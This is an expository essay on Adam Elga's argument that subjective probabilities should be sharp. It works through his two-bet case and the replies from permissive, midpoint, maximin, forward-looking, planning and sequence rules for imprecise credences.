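# Elga's two-bet argument that subjective probabilities should be sharp

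## The two bets and the case against imprecise credences

A credence, also called a subjective probability, is a person's degree of belief in a proposition. It is usually written as a number between 0 and 1, so someone who thinks rain tomorrow is slightly more likely than not might have a credence of 0.55, or 55%. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether a rational person must always have an exact credence. Many think that a range, such as 10% to 80%, can be the right response to thin or ambiguous evidence. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argued that a perfectly rational agent never has a range.

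Elga's argument uses two bets, offered one after the other, that together guarantee a profit. Someone with a sharp credence, meaning one exact number, will always take at least one of them. Someone with an imprecise credence, meaning a range, seems free to turn down both. Elga claims that no acceptable rule for acting on a range forbids turning down both while still letting the range make a difference to how the person acts.

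### Expected value and credal sets

On the standard theory of rational choice, a perfectly rational agent always picks an act whose expected value is at least as high as that of any alternative. An act's expected value is the average of the amounts it could bring, each weighted by the agent's credence that the act will bring it. Elga's example is a bet that pays $50 if it rains and costs $4 if it does not. For an agent whose credence in rain is 20%, the bet's expected value is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4, or $6.80. Refusing has an expected value of $0, so she takes the bet.

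To simplify, Elga assumes that the agent values money linearly, so that each extra dollar matters to her as much as the last, and that taking a bet doesn't affect whether she wins it. The second assumption would fail if, for example, a baseball player bet on a series he was playing in.

The calculation requires a single probability function, which assigns numbers to propositions following the laws of probability (the numbers for H and not-H, for instance, must add up to 1). The usual model of an agent with imprecise credences instead gives her a set of these functions, which the philosopher Isaac Levi named a credal set. Her credence in H is the spread of values that the functions assign to H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which every member has complete and exact opinions. If all the members rank one act above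 another, the agent's choice is easy. If they disagree, expected value alone does not settle what she should do, so the theory needs a further rule, and Elga's argument is about what that rule could be.

### Why a range might be the right response

Some evidence plainly supports an exact credence. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, with no pattern, one's credence in heads on the next toss should be very close to 83%. Scarce evidence can also support an exact credence. Hardly anyone has evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet a credence of 50% is obviously about right.

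Elga then describes a stranger who walks up to you in the street and pulls three things out of a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. He asks how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste. There are no statistics on the bags of such strangers, and no symmetry in the situation to suggest even odds. Credences of 18%, 54% and 91% all look arbitrary.

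Those who defend ranges say that every exact answer here goes beyond the evidence. In a 2005 passage that Elga quotes, James Joyce says that the indefiniteness of the evidence is reflected in the spread of values across all the credence functions that the evidence does not exclude. He writes that imprecise credences "are the proper response to unspecific evidence". Scott Sturgeon says that fuzzy evidence "warrants at best a fuzzy attitude". The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book set out much of the mathematics of the subject, regards lack of information as the most important source of imprecision.

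Suppose you have watched one coin land heads about half the time in a hundred tosses, and you know nothing about the bias of another. A sharp agent who reasons from symmetry has a credence of 50% in heads for both, which seems to lose a real difference between the two cases. Credal sets can keep that difference by assigning exactly 50% to the tested coin and the whole range from 0 to 100% to the untested one.

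A defender of sharp credences can reply that the two credences differ in how they would respond to new evidence. One more toss should barely change the credence about the tested coin but should change the credence about the other coin a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this captures a distinction, but objects that it does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the tested coin. The entry also concedes that the width of a range is a poor measure of how much evidence it is based on. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave you with a wide range and plenty of evidence. So the coin example gives some support to the view that ranges are sometimes reasonable, but much less to any particular method for setting their width.

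None of these writers is merely making allowances for limited human brainpower. On that much weaker view, each of us ought to have an exact credence but cannot work it out or find it by introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* links the idea of an exact credence hidden in a "black box" with the mathematician I. J. Good, though it doubts that he held quite that view. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, carefully distinguishes his own position from it. He reserves "imprecise" for the hidden exact credence and calls his own ranges "indeterminate"; most later authors use "imprecise" for both. On Levi's account, "even superhumans" ought not always to have sharp credences. An agent may decline to settle on a number because of "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be unwarranted and arbitrary.

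Elga accepts this way of framing the dispute. He says that an exact credence about the bag still seems wrong however many computers and brain upgrades the agent has. This matters because his conclusion is about perfectly rational agents. If ranges were only a concession to agents' limitations, he and their defenders would not disagree. He also targets the most modest version of the opposing view, that a perfectly rational agent *may* have imprecise credences. If that is false, so are the stronger views on which the evidence sometimes requires them.

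### The two bets

Let H be any proposition, for example that it will rain tomorrow. The agent will be offered Bet A and, immediately after deciding whether to take it, Bet B.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

She can end up in four positions.

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | +$5 | +$5 |
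| Accept A only | −$10 | +$15 |
| Accept B only | +$15 | −$10 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |

Accepting both bets brings $5 whatever the weather. This is the reverse of a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Lennertz (2022) mentions in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* that Alan Hájek calls the reverse case a "Czech Book". Refusing both bets is a dominated sequence, meaning a series of choices that turns out worse than another available series no matter how the world is.

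Elga claims only that the agent should accept at least one of the bets, not that she must accept both. If her credence in H is 90%, Bet B alone has an expected value of $12.50, so it would be silly to take both bets for a certain $5.

Sharp agents always do. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the algebra. Write *x* for the agent's credence in H. Then:

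- Bet A is worth 15(1 − *x*) − 10*x* = 15 − 25*x*, which is positive when *x* is below 60%.
- Bet B is worth 15*x* − 10(1 − *x*) = 25*x* − 10, which is positive when *x* is above 40%.

Every number is below 60%, above 40%, or both, so at least one of the bets must be worth taking. This also follows from adding the two expected values, because the *x* cancels and the total is always $5. An agent with a credence of exactly 60% may accept or reject Bet A, but she must accept Bet B, which is worth $5 to her.

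The main premise extends this verdict to any perfectly rational agent who faces Bet A and then Bet B. She will accept at least one of them, provided that she knows the whole setup in advance, keeps the same opinion about H throughout, and values money linearly.

Elga needs the conditions about disclosure and stable opinion because, without them, an agent could reasonably pass up the sure gain from taking both bets. An agent who did not know that Bet B was coming might sensibly refuse Bet A. An agent whose credence in H fell from 70% to 30% between the offers would refuse each bet when it was worth −$2.50 to her, and neither refusal would be a mistake. So Elga stipulates that she neither gains nor loses evidence and does not change her mind about how to interpret the evidence she has. The condition about money is for convenience, since he thinks the example could be reworked for other ways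 of valuing money.

Elga supports the premise that a perfectly rational agent would not refuse both bets by pointing out that refusing both leaves her worse off in every case than accepting both, and that she can see this beforehand. To a reader who still disagrees, he says he has "no additional arguments", and asks the reader to imagine the situation vividly and agree that something has gone wrong. Mahtani agrees with Elga and thinks no argument is necessary, because turning down both bets would just be stupid.

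I think this is less of a weakness than it sounds, since most arguments about rationality rest on some judgment of this kind. But a critic can point out that the agent refuses the bets in two separate choices, and the premise rules out refusing both without specifying which refusal was the mistake. Levi, for example, allowed that a rational agent could refuse both.

Lennertz traces earlier versions of Elga's problem to Peter Hammond in 1988 and Teddy Seidenfeld in 1994, neither of whom considered it decisive against imprecise credences.

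### Permissive rules

Now suppose that the agent's credence in H runs from 10% to 80%. Her credal set contains functions that assign H every value in between, and the functions at the two ends give the bets these expected values:

| Option | H at 10% | H at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept Bet A alone | +$12.50 | −$5.00 |
| Accept Bet B alone | −$7.50 | +$10.00 |
| Accept both | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |

For each bet, some functions in the credal set favor accepting it and others favor rejecting it. The most natural response is a permissive rule, which allows either choice in such cases. Under Levi's rule, the best known of this type, a rational agent must choose only E-admissible acts, which are those with the highest expected value on at least one function in the credal set. Levi lets her then apply further tests, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but E-admissibility by itself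 permits a wide range of choices.

Elga agrees that a permissive rule fits the spirit of imprecise credences. If the evidence is too unspecific to fix a number, we would expect it to leave many bets optional too. But the rule lets the agent refuse Bet A, because refusing is best on the function that puts H at 80%. It then lets her refuse Bet B, because refusing is best on the function that puts H at 10%. She can therefore pass up a sure gain of $5 without breaking the rule at either step.

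No member of her committee would have advised refusing both bets, because refusing Bet A makes sense only with a credence of at least 60%, and refusing Bet B only with a credence of at most 40%. The permissive rule lets her follow one function for one choice and a different function for the next. Levi defends this freedom in discussing another pair of choices, where he sees no obligation to optimise by the same function both times.

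The argument also depends on the bets being offered one after the other. If the agent chose one row of the payoff table in a single decision, E-admissibility would rule out refusing both bets, because accepting both has an expected value of $5 and refusing both has an expected value of $0 under every probability function in her set.

Elga points out that for any imprecise credence, however slight the imprecision, some pair of bets plays the same role. Suppose the range is 50% to 51%. One bet loses $12.30 if H is true and wins $12.70 if it is false, and the other wins $12.45 if H is true and loses $12.55 if it is false. The thresholds are 50.8% and 50.2%, both inside the range, so both bets are optional. Together they guarantee a profit of 15 cents. For bets of a given size, a narrower range makes the forgone profit smaller but does not remove it.

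Elga concluded that a family of published rules fails this test, including rules from Levi, Walley, Good and Seidenfeld. He later withdrew this conclusion for one of them, maximin, under which the agent chooses the act whose lowest expected value across the credal set is highest.

### The midpoint rule

If permissive rules allow too much, the obvious remedy is a stricter rule. Under the midpoint rule, the agent evaluates bets as though her credence were the middle of her range. The middle of 10% to 80% is 45%, which makes Bet A worth $3.75 and Bet B worth $1.25. She therefore accepts both and gains $5, which is consistent with the argument's main premise.

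Elga objects that the midpoint rule makes an agent with a range of credences act as if she had a single sharp one. Under this rule, an agent with the 10% to 80% range must value a ticket that pays $100 if the stranger's next object is toothpaste, and nothing otherwise, at exactly $45. She should pay any price up to $45 and no more. But she was given a range because the evidence about the bag does not single out 45% or any other number. If it is odd for such evidence to require an exact credence, it is just as odd for it to require an exact price.

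A defender could say that the exact price is only a practical device and that the underlying belief remains as imprecise as before. Joyce says something close to this in a 2010 passage quoted by Lennertz, where he describes an agent who acts in a particular decision as if her beliefs were more exact than they are, while her actual credences stay the same. But Joyce also lets her do this differently in different contexts. If nothing stops her from acting as if H were 80% likely when Bet A arrives and 10% likely when Bet B arrives, she can again refuse both. If she must use the same exact number every time, Elga will ask what the rest of the range is for. I find this the most persuasive part of his case, because it applies to any rule that turns a range into fixed betting odds, whichever point the rule picks.

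In his paper, Elga mistakenly claimed that the midpoint rule makes people bet just as if they had sharp credences. He withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) and credited the correction to Sarah Moss, who had constructed an agent who follows the rule but bets in a way that no rational agent with sharp credences would.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and that the agent's credal set contains three functions, which give the candidates these chances:

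- (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)
- (0.2, 0.6, 0.2)
- (0.2, 0.2, 0.6)

Each function's numbers add up to 1, as they should. But the range for every candidate runs from 0.2 to 0.6, so the three midpoints are 0.4 each and add up to 1.2. No sharp agent could have those three credences, because her credences in outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility must add up to 1. If someone offers the midpoint agent a $100 ticket on each candidate and she prices each ticket separately, she values them at $40 each, or $120 in total, even though exactly one ticket will pay and the full set is therefore worth $100.

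This problem does not appear in the original two bets because they concern only H and its negation. A range of 10% to 80% for H means a range of 20% to 90% for not-H, and the midpoints, 45% and 55%, add up to 100%. As Elga says, the correction therefore leaves the midpoint rule in even worse shape than he had claimed.

One could avoid the incoherence by telling the agent to pick a single function from her credal set and always act on it. Lennertz suggests that Elga probably had something like this in mind. But the proposal runs into the original objection, because if she acts on one function in every decision, it is unclear in what sense her credences differ from the ones that function gives.

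### Sharp credences without a single right answer

Elga argues that credences should be sharp, but he does not say that the evidence about the bag supports one correct number, which we ought to find. The claim that any body of evidence permits only one credence is a separate thesis, which philosophers call Uniqueness, and the requirement of sharpness does not imply it.

Suppose one person who has watched the stranger has a credence of 30% in toothpaste and another has 70%. Both credences are sharp, and Elga's argument leaves open that both are reasonable. Offered the two bets on toothpaste, the first person takes Bet A and the second takes Bet B, and neither throws away a sure profit. Elga does rule out a third person who has the same evidence but whose credence is the whole interval from 30% to 70%.

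This makes his conclusion easier to accept, but it does not answer Levi's complaint about arbitrariness. If the evidence allows both 30% and 70%, a person who settles on 30% has no evidence that favours it over 70%. Elga acknowledges that requiring sharpness while denying Uniqueness may well raise difficulties, but he sets them aside. His argument is about how having a range of probabilities affects a person's choices, and it does not establish which single probability the person should have.

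### What a rule for ranges would have to do

Because the permissive rules and the midpoint rule fail, anyone defending imprecise credences needs a different rule that meets three conditions. First, refusing both bets must be irrational under the rule. Second, the rule must leave some choices open, which Elga tests with Bet B alone. An agent with a credence of 10% to 80% who hasn't been offered Bet A should be free to accept or refuse Bet B. Third, there must be a natural reason for both verdicts, beyond the rule having been designed to get these two bets right. Elga could think of only three types of proposal that might qualify, and he rejects them all. On these proposals, refusing Bet A narrows the agent's credence, commits her to a plan, or makes a second refusal part of an irrational sequence.

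## Replies that look ahead to the second bet

Elga's three candidates leave out a simpler possibility. An agent who knows that Bet B is coming can work out what she will do then and use that to decide about Bet A. Game theorists call this backward induction. It helps most if her decision rule is maximin, which picks the act with the best worst case. The statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised this point with Elga in correspondence. Sahlin and Weirich made it in print in *Unsharp sharpness*, as did Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*.

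### Maximin and the two bets

For the agent whose credence in H runs from 10% to 80%, each bet has a negative expected value on some function in her set, so maximin requires her to refuse either one if it is offered alone. She will not necessarily refuse both when they are offered in sequence, because she may already hold Bet A when Bet B arrives, and that changes what she stands to win or lose by accepting Bet B.

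| Her earlier choice | Lowest expected value if she accepts Bet B | Lowest expected value if she refuses Bet B | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted Bet A | +$5.00 | −$5.00 | Accepts Bet B |
| Refused Bet A | −$7.50 | $0.00 | Refuses Bet B |

If the agent has accepted Bet A, she will also accept Bet B, because it cancels her risk. If she has refused Bet A, she will refuse Bet B too, because on its own it is just a gamble. She can foresee this when she decides about Bet A, so she is choosing between accepting both bets, for a certain $5, and refusing both, for nothing. She therefore accepts Bet A, and then Bet B.

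She makes no promise to herself, and her opinion about H never changes. She takes Bet B when it is offered because maximin favors taking it at that moment. Mahtani observes that she would refuse Bet B alone but accept it after taking Bet A, and that the two situations differ in something she cares about. Her worst expected value if she accepts Bet B is −$7.50 when it is offered alone and +$5 when she has already taken Bet A.

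Because of this reasoning, Elga withdrew his charge against maximin in the 2012 errata, where he said he should have seen the mistake long before.

It's less clear that maximin meets all of Elga's requirements for a rule. He wanted Bet B to be optional when offered alone, but a maximin agent must refuse it. Her range does affect how she acts, though. She turns down Bet A alone and Bet B alone, which no sharp agent would do. She will pay at most $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true and won't sell one for less than $80, whereas the midpoint rule sets both prices at $45. Elga could object that $10 and $80 are just as exact as $45, and that unspecific evidence doesn't single them out either. But that is an objection to ranges with exact endpoints, and the two bets don't support it.

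### What she has to know about herself

The maximin agent accepts Bet A only because she trusts her prediction about Bet B. Chandler sets out what that takes. Elga's main premise requires that she know both bets are coming and that her opinion about H in fact stay the same. Chandler's weaker premise applies only to an agent who is also certain of four things:

- She will choose rationally when Bet B arrives.
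- Her credal set is what she takes it to be.
- Her credence in H will not change between the bets.
- She will remember what she did about Bet A.

Chandler proves that a maximin agent who meets these conditions never refuses both bets, whatever her range. If the bottom of her range is above 40%, Bet B has a positive expected value on every function, so she will take it even after refusing Bet A. If the bottom is 40% or lower, refusing Bet A has a worst case no better than $0, while accepting it has a worst case of at least $5, so she accepts Bet A.

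Without the extra conditions, she can end up refusing both bets. Suppose she thinks there is only a 40% chance that she would accept Bet B after accepting Bet A, and she is sure that she would refuse Bet B if she refused Bet A. At 80%, accepting Bet A is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5), or −$1, so she refuses Bet A and then Bet B. This violates Elga's main premise but not Chandler's.

Chandler objects that Elga gives no reason to insist on the stronger premise. Someone who fears that she will mishandle the second step has a reason to avoid the first. Elga might answer that a perfectly rational agent with full disclosure would have no such fear, so the two premises would be nearly equivalent. Sharp credences still have one advantage, because, as Chandler also shows, an agent who has them satisfies even the stronger premise, however little she trusts her later self.

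### Why permissive rules gain so little

Chandler shows that even the weaker premise rules out three popular permissive rules: E-admissibility and two looser rules, maximality and interval dominance. Maximality allows an act unless some single alternative is better on every function in the credal set. Interval dominance allows an act unless its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some alternative.

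A short calculation shows what goes wrong. Let *x* be the probability of H on one function in the agent's set. Let *q*₁ be the probability that she will accept Bet B if she has accepted Bet A, and *q*₀ the probability that she will accept it if she has refused Bet A. Suppose that every function agrees on these two numbers, and that her later choice gives no evidence about H. Then:

- Accepting Bet A is worth 15 − 25*x* + *q*₁(25*x* − 10).
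- Refusing Bet A is worth *q*₀(25*x* − 10).
- Accepting is therefore better by 15 − 25*x* + (*q*₁ − *q*₀)(25*x* − 10).

If *q*₁ and *q*₀ are equal, the last term is zero, and knowing that Bet B is coming doesn't change the value of Bet A. At 80% the expression becomes −5 + 10(*q*₁ − *q*₀), so the functions in the 10% to 80% range all favor accepting Bet A only if *q*₁ exceeds *q*₀ by more than 0.5. Looking ahead therefore helps only if accepting Bet A makes her much more likely to accept Bet B.

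Maximin guarantees this because it makes *q*₁ equal to 1 and *q*₀ equal to 0, so accepting Bet A is better by $5 on every function. E-admissibility does not guarantee it, because it lets her accept or refuse Bet B whether or not she accepted Bet A. If she thinks she is equally likely to take Bet B either way, refusing Bet A is still best at 80%, so the rule allows her to refuse Bet A and then Bet B. Mahtani gives the same diagnosis. Looking ahead works for rules that settle what the agent will do. She says it also works for maximax, which tells the agent to pick the act with the highest best case. Chandler had left open whether it does.

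In a July 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael St Jules responded to Elga's paper with a look-ahead argument meant to work without such a rule. He argued that if the agent accepts Bet A, she cannot end up refusing both bets. If she refuses Bet A and can't guarantee that she will accept Bet B, she might refuse both. So accepting Bet A sometimes leads to a better result than refusing it, however the world turns out, and otherwise the two results are incomparable. He concluded that she should ignore the incomparable cases and accept Bet A.

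Suppose she will decide on Bet B as if by tossing a coin, with one toss if she accepts Bet A and a separate toss if she refuses it. This gives four equally likely pairs, each combining a result of accepting Bet A with a result of refusing it. Under the probability function that puts H at 80%, their values are as follows.

| If she accepts Bet A, she ends up with | If she refuses Bet A, she ends up with | Gain from accepting Bet A |
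|---|---|---|
| Both bets | Neither bet | +$5 |
| Both bets | Bet B only | −$5 |
| Bet A only | Neither bet | −$5 |
| Bet A only | Bet B only | −$15 |

St Jules's argument uses only the top row, where accepting Bet A is better whether or not H is true. Under the probability function that gives H 80%, accepting Bet A is on average $5 worse than rejecting it across all four rows. If she would make the same choice about Bet B whether or not she accepted Bet A, the top row doesn't apply.

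Backward induction alone therefore doesn't show that she must accept Bet A. The argument also depends on a principle that St Jules explicitly includes, that she may set incomparable cases aside. Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper, objected that ranges were supposed to make Bet A optional. St Jules replied that they make it optional when it comes alone, but not necessarily when another bet will follow. That seems right, and Elga's own conditions allow it, but the principle about incomparable cases needs defending.

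### Paying to avoid free information

Maximin passes Elga's test, but he objects that an agent who follows it will sometimes pay not to learn something relevant to her decision. He credits this result to a 2004 paper by Seidenfeld and a simple example of it to Yoaav Isaacs.

In a case with the same range, someone will toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with H. A ticket costs $0.40 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads and H is true, or if it lands tails and H is false. Before the toss, every function in the agent's credal set gives the ticket a 50% chance of paying, because for a function that puts H at *x*, the chance is 0.5*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*) = 0.5. The ticket is therefore worth $0.10 more than it costs, and she buys it.

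Suppose she sees the coin before she decides. If it landed heads, the ticket pays only if H is true, so its probability of paying ranges from 10% to 80%. Its lowest expected value, after subtracting the price, is −$0.30, and she refuses it. If it landed tails, the ticket pays only if H is false, so the range is 20% to 90%. The lowest expected value is then −$0.20, and she also refuses it. Statisticians call this widening of the range "dilation".

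She knows in advance that she will refuse the ticket if she sees the coin, whichever way it lands. Not looking is worth $0.10 to her and looking is worth nothing, so she would pay up to $0.10 to keep the result hidden. She earned $5 from the two bets by looking ahead, but looking ahead now gives her a reason to avoid evidence.

An agent with sharp credences who maximises expected value never has such a reason, because I. J. Good proved that she will not pay to turn down free evidence before a decision. With a credence of 80% in H, for example, she would buy the ticket after seeing heads and refuse it after seeing tails, so looking would raise the expected value of the offer from $0.10 to $0.20.

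Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016), keep imprecise credences and give up the general principle that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational. The ticket example suggests a defense. Good's sharp agent expects her later choice to be the best one by her present standards, given what she will then know. The maximin agent expects to turn down a ticket that she now considers a good buy on every function in her set, so it makes sense for her to avoid the coin. But she will turn it down only because of her own rule, and a critic will say that a good rule would not put her in this position. So the example does count against maximin. Whether it counts enough depends, as Mahtani says, on how the faults of each rule compare with the implausibility of requiring sharp credences everywhere.

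### Unstable betting

Mahtani thinks that going through the rules one by one could take forever, since theorists can always devise another. She instead attacks the assumption, shared by all the look-ahead replies, that the agent can predict whether she will accept Bet B.

Mahtani's example is a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day. You would happily buy it for one cent and refuse it at 99 cents. At 45 cents you might waver, and whatever you decided, you could easily have decided otherwise with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani compares this to guessing whether a large jar contains at least 150 sweets. Your answer might depend on a passing feeling or a coin toss, and neither you nor an onlooker could reliably predict it. For a $1 bet on a fair coin, your betting is unstable in this way only at a price of exactly 50 cents. If your credence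 is instead 10% to 80%, she says, it is typically unstable at every price between 10 and 80 cents.

Bet B has the same odds as a $1 ticket on H that costs 40 cents, which is well inside the range. So an agent who has refused Bet A cannot tell whether she would accept Bet B, and Mahtani argues that the same is true if she has accepted Bet A. In terms of the earlier calculation, nothing ensures that *q*₁ is far enough above *q*₀.

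The obvious reply is that a rational agent follows maximin and knows it, so her betting is stable. Mahtani answers that this misdescribes the people whose wavering made ranges of probabilities seem plausible. She grants that maximin might be a rough model of how they behave, but the look-ahead reply requires the agent to follow the rule exactly and be sure that she will.

How damaging this is depends on why one believed in ranges. Mahtani asks what reason we would have to say that someone lacks sharp credences if her betting were perfectly stable. An experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg, which Chandler describes, provides a reason. A third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are yellow or black in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on yellow, but would rather bet on "yellow or black" than on "red or black". No sharp credences fit both preferences, since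 the first requires red to be more likely than yellow and the second requires the reverse. Maximin fits both, and a person could have these preferences without ever wavering.

Levi and Joyce also base ranges of probabilities on unspecific evidence, and a perfectly rational agent could have such evidence and still bet predictably. Mahtani says instability is typical of imprecise credences but not essential to them. Her argument is therefore strong against anyone who uses maximin to explain how ordinary people avoid refusing both bets, but weaker against someone who, like Elga, is asking about perfect rationality.

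Mahtani argues that unstable betting is a problem for Elga too. If a person can have sharp credences and still bet unstably, then sharp credences don't explain why it is irrational to refuse both bets. If sharp credences require stable betting, then we are all irrational, because we all waver over bets like the one on London rain. Elga can say that we only fall short of an ideal. Mahtani replies that refusing both bets is stupid in the everyday sense, and that an ideal nobody meets can't explain why ordinary people wouldn't refuse both. She concludes that every position has a drawback, and that the planning and sequence proposals are still serious options.

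### Sud's forward-looking rule

In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) tries to keep the permissiveness that maximin lacks. A sequence of choices is admissible if it would be E-admissible as a single choice. For the 10% to 80% agent, every sequence except refusing both bets is admissible.

Under Sud's rule, an act must belong to some admissible sequence that starts now, and it must not be what Sud calls "sequence-dominated". An act is sequence-dominated if it could lead to an inadmissible sequence through later choices the rule permits, and some other act would lead to an admissible sequence whatever the agent did later.

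If the agent refuses Bet A, the rule will permit her to refuse Bet B too, and she may end up with neither. If she accepts Bet A, either choice about Bet B is admissible. So the rule requires her to accept Bet A. Bet B is optional when it comes alone, as Elga wanted, and the rule treats it the same way after she has refused Bet A. The rule also avoids Mahtani's objection about prediction, because the agent only has to know what she will be permitted to do, not what she will do.

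This is close to St Jules's reasoning, but Sud states and defends the missing principle. Sud compares the principle to the familiar norm in game theory that a player should not choose a strategy if another does at least as well whatever the other players do, and sometimes does better. The agent treats her later self a little like another player.

The rule has some odd results, several of which Sud acknowledges:

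- If the bets come in the opposite order, she must accept Bet B instead of Bet A.
- She must accept Bet A even if she is certain that she would take Bet B after refusing it.
- If her twin, who has the same credences and cares only about her money, will decide about Bet B for her, she may refuse Bet A, although the possible payoffs are the same.

Sud replies to the twin case that refusing both bets no longer seems irrational when two people make the choices. The case of the agent who is certain about Bet B looks like a more serious objection, since the rule guards against a mistake that she knows she won't make. Bradley adds, in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, that ambiguity aversion over time is hard to make sense of under Sud's rule. Ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds that people show with Ellsberg's urn, is one reason for having imprecise credences.

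Sud proves that the rule always produces an admissible sequence when the agent faces a finite series of choices, each between two bets on the same proposition. The strategy fails when each choice has three options. In his example, a game-show contestant picks one of Doors 1 to 3, then one of Doors 4 to 6, and receives the sum of the two payoffs.

| Door | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
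| 1 | $9 | $5 |
| 2 | $5 | $10 |
| 3 | $8 | $7 |
| 4 | $4 | −$4 |
| 5 | −$4 | $4 |
| 6 | $2 | $2 |

Sud gives the contestant a credence of 0 to 100%, but 10% to 80% has the same effect. At the second choice, Door 4 is best if H is 80% likely, Door 5 is best if H is 10% likely, and Door 6 is best in the middle, so all three are permitted. Each of the first three doors can then lead to a total that is worse than another available total whether or not H is true:

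- Door 1 followed by Door 5 pays $5 or $9, and Doors 2 and 6 would have paid $7 or $12.
- Door 2 followed by Door 4 pays $9 or $6, and Doors 3 and 6 would have paid $10 or $9.
- Door 3 followed by Door 5 pays $4 or $11, and Doors 2 and 6 would again have paid $7 or $12.

No first choice protects the contestant from what he might choose later. Sud concludes that this puzzle repairs Elga's argument, though he thinks that avoiding sequence-dominated acts might still be part of a correct theory. A maximin agent with the 10% to 80% range avoids this problem. She predicts that she will choose Door 6 second whatever she does first, so she starts with Door 3. Her expected total is then at least $9.10 on every probability function in her set.

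## Replies that judge whole sequences or allow refusing both bets

The look-ahead replies are meant to show that a rational agent accepts Bet A. The three proposals that Elga considers and rejects allow the agent to refuse Bet A, but are meant to ensure that she then accepts Bet B. Other writers reject Elga's main premise and say that she may sometimes refuse both bets.

### Narrowing the range

On the narrowing proposal, an agent who acts drops from her credal set every probability function that doesn't endorse what she did. Refusing Bet A makes sense only if H is at least 60% likely, so refusing it shrinks her range for H from 10–80% to 60–80%. Bet B is then worth at least $5 on every remaining function, and she takes it. If nobody had offered her Bet A, her range would still be wide and Bet B would be optional, as Elga wants.

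He objects that the agent has to change her opinion without any relevant evidence. Suppose she is so unsure about rain that she could reasonably wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that isn't waterproof. On the narrowing proposal, wearing the poncho makes her confident that it will rain, and wearing the jacket makes her confident that it won't. But she has learned only which one she chose. She knows that her clothes don't affect the weather and that her choice of coat doesn't reflect any special sense for rain.

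The narrowing proposal requires her to narrow her range for a reason that has nothing to do with the weather. One might answer that she is only moving from one reasonable state to another, since Elga allows that several credences may be reasonable on the same evidence. But this doesn't explain why she must move. The proposal also fits badly with the usual case for ranges, because if unspecific evidence calls for a wide range before she gets dressed, it still calls for one afterwards.

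Mahtani adds an example about a forgetful bookie. He offers you two tickets that each pay $1 if it rains, one for 50 cents and one for 51. You buy both on a whim. Five minutes later he comes back, says that the betting slips have blown away and the bets are off, and makes the same offer again. Mahtani thinks that someone with a wide range might well refuse both tickets this time and still be rational. The narrowing proposal rules this out, because buying the 51-cent ticket removed every function that gives rain a probability below 51%.

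### Planning and the Sally case

The planning proposal leaves the agent's opinion unchanged. When she refuses Bet A, she also forms a plan to take Bet B, and she carries it out unless something unforeseen happens. An agent who hears only about Bet B has no such plan, so she may accept or refuse that bet.

Against this, Elga describes Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence that it will rain. In one situation she has refused Bet A and now has to decide about Bet B. In the other, Bet B is the only bet anyone offers her. The payoffs of taking or refusing Bet B are the same in both, and so is her opinion about the rain. Elga concludes that rationality must ask the same of her in both situations, whereas the planning proposal lets her refuse Bet B only when it comes alone. (The published paper swaps the words "first" and "second" for these situations on page 10, as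 Elga's errata say. The same slip occurs at the top of page 9, which the errata don't mention.)

The obvious answer is that refusing Bet B would break Sally's plan in one situation and not in the other. Elga responds by asking whether she minds breaking her plans. If it makes her feel guilty, or if she finds reconsidering burdensome, then she cares about something besides money and the example has changed. If she doesn't mind, it is mysterious why the plan should matter. He compares a bare rule against breaking plans to a bare rule against breaking mirrors. The same response would work against the suggestion that Sally might dislike ending up with a dominated sequence.

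Resolute choice theorists, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reject this treatment of plans. They think a rational agent must sometimes carry out her plan even when doing so doesn't particularly serve her desires at the time, and they point to cases where people who keep their plans do better by their own standards than people who don't. Elga doesn't try to settle that debate, but he finds one objection to resolute choice convincing. If a plan is only a means to getting what you want, it is odd to stick to it when dropping it would serve you better. Michael Bratman adapted this objection from J. J. C. Smart's charge that rule utilitarians worship rules.

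That objection is weaker here than usual because an agent with the 10% to 80% range is already permitted to take Bet B. She needs the plan only to choose between options that her credences permit.

Keeping the plan doesn't reliably make Sally better off. Once she has refused Bet A, she can no longer get the sure $5. If she keeps her plan and the day is dry, she loses $10, whereas she would have lost nothing by breaking it. Someone who always keeps such plans never ends up with a dominated sequence, but may well end up poorer than someone who breaks them. Resolute choice makes more sense if Sally plans from the start to accept both bets, because carrying out that plan guarantees her the $5.

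### Judging the two choices together

Under the sequence proposal, an agent may refuse either Bet A or Bet B, but may not refuse one after the other. Elga adapted it from unpublished comments by Caspar Hare and from a principle called Caprice, which Weatherson defends in *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*. A rule of this kind requires an agent's decisions to all make sense on the same function in her credal set. No function supports both refusals, so the rule forbids refusing both bets.

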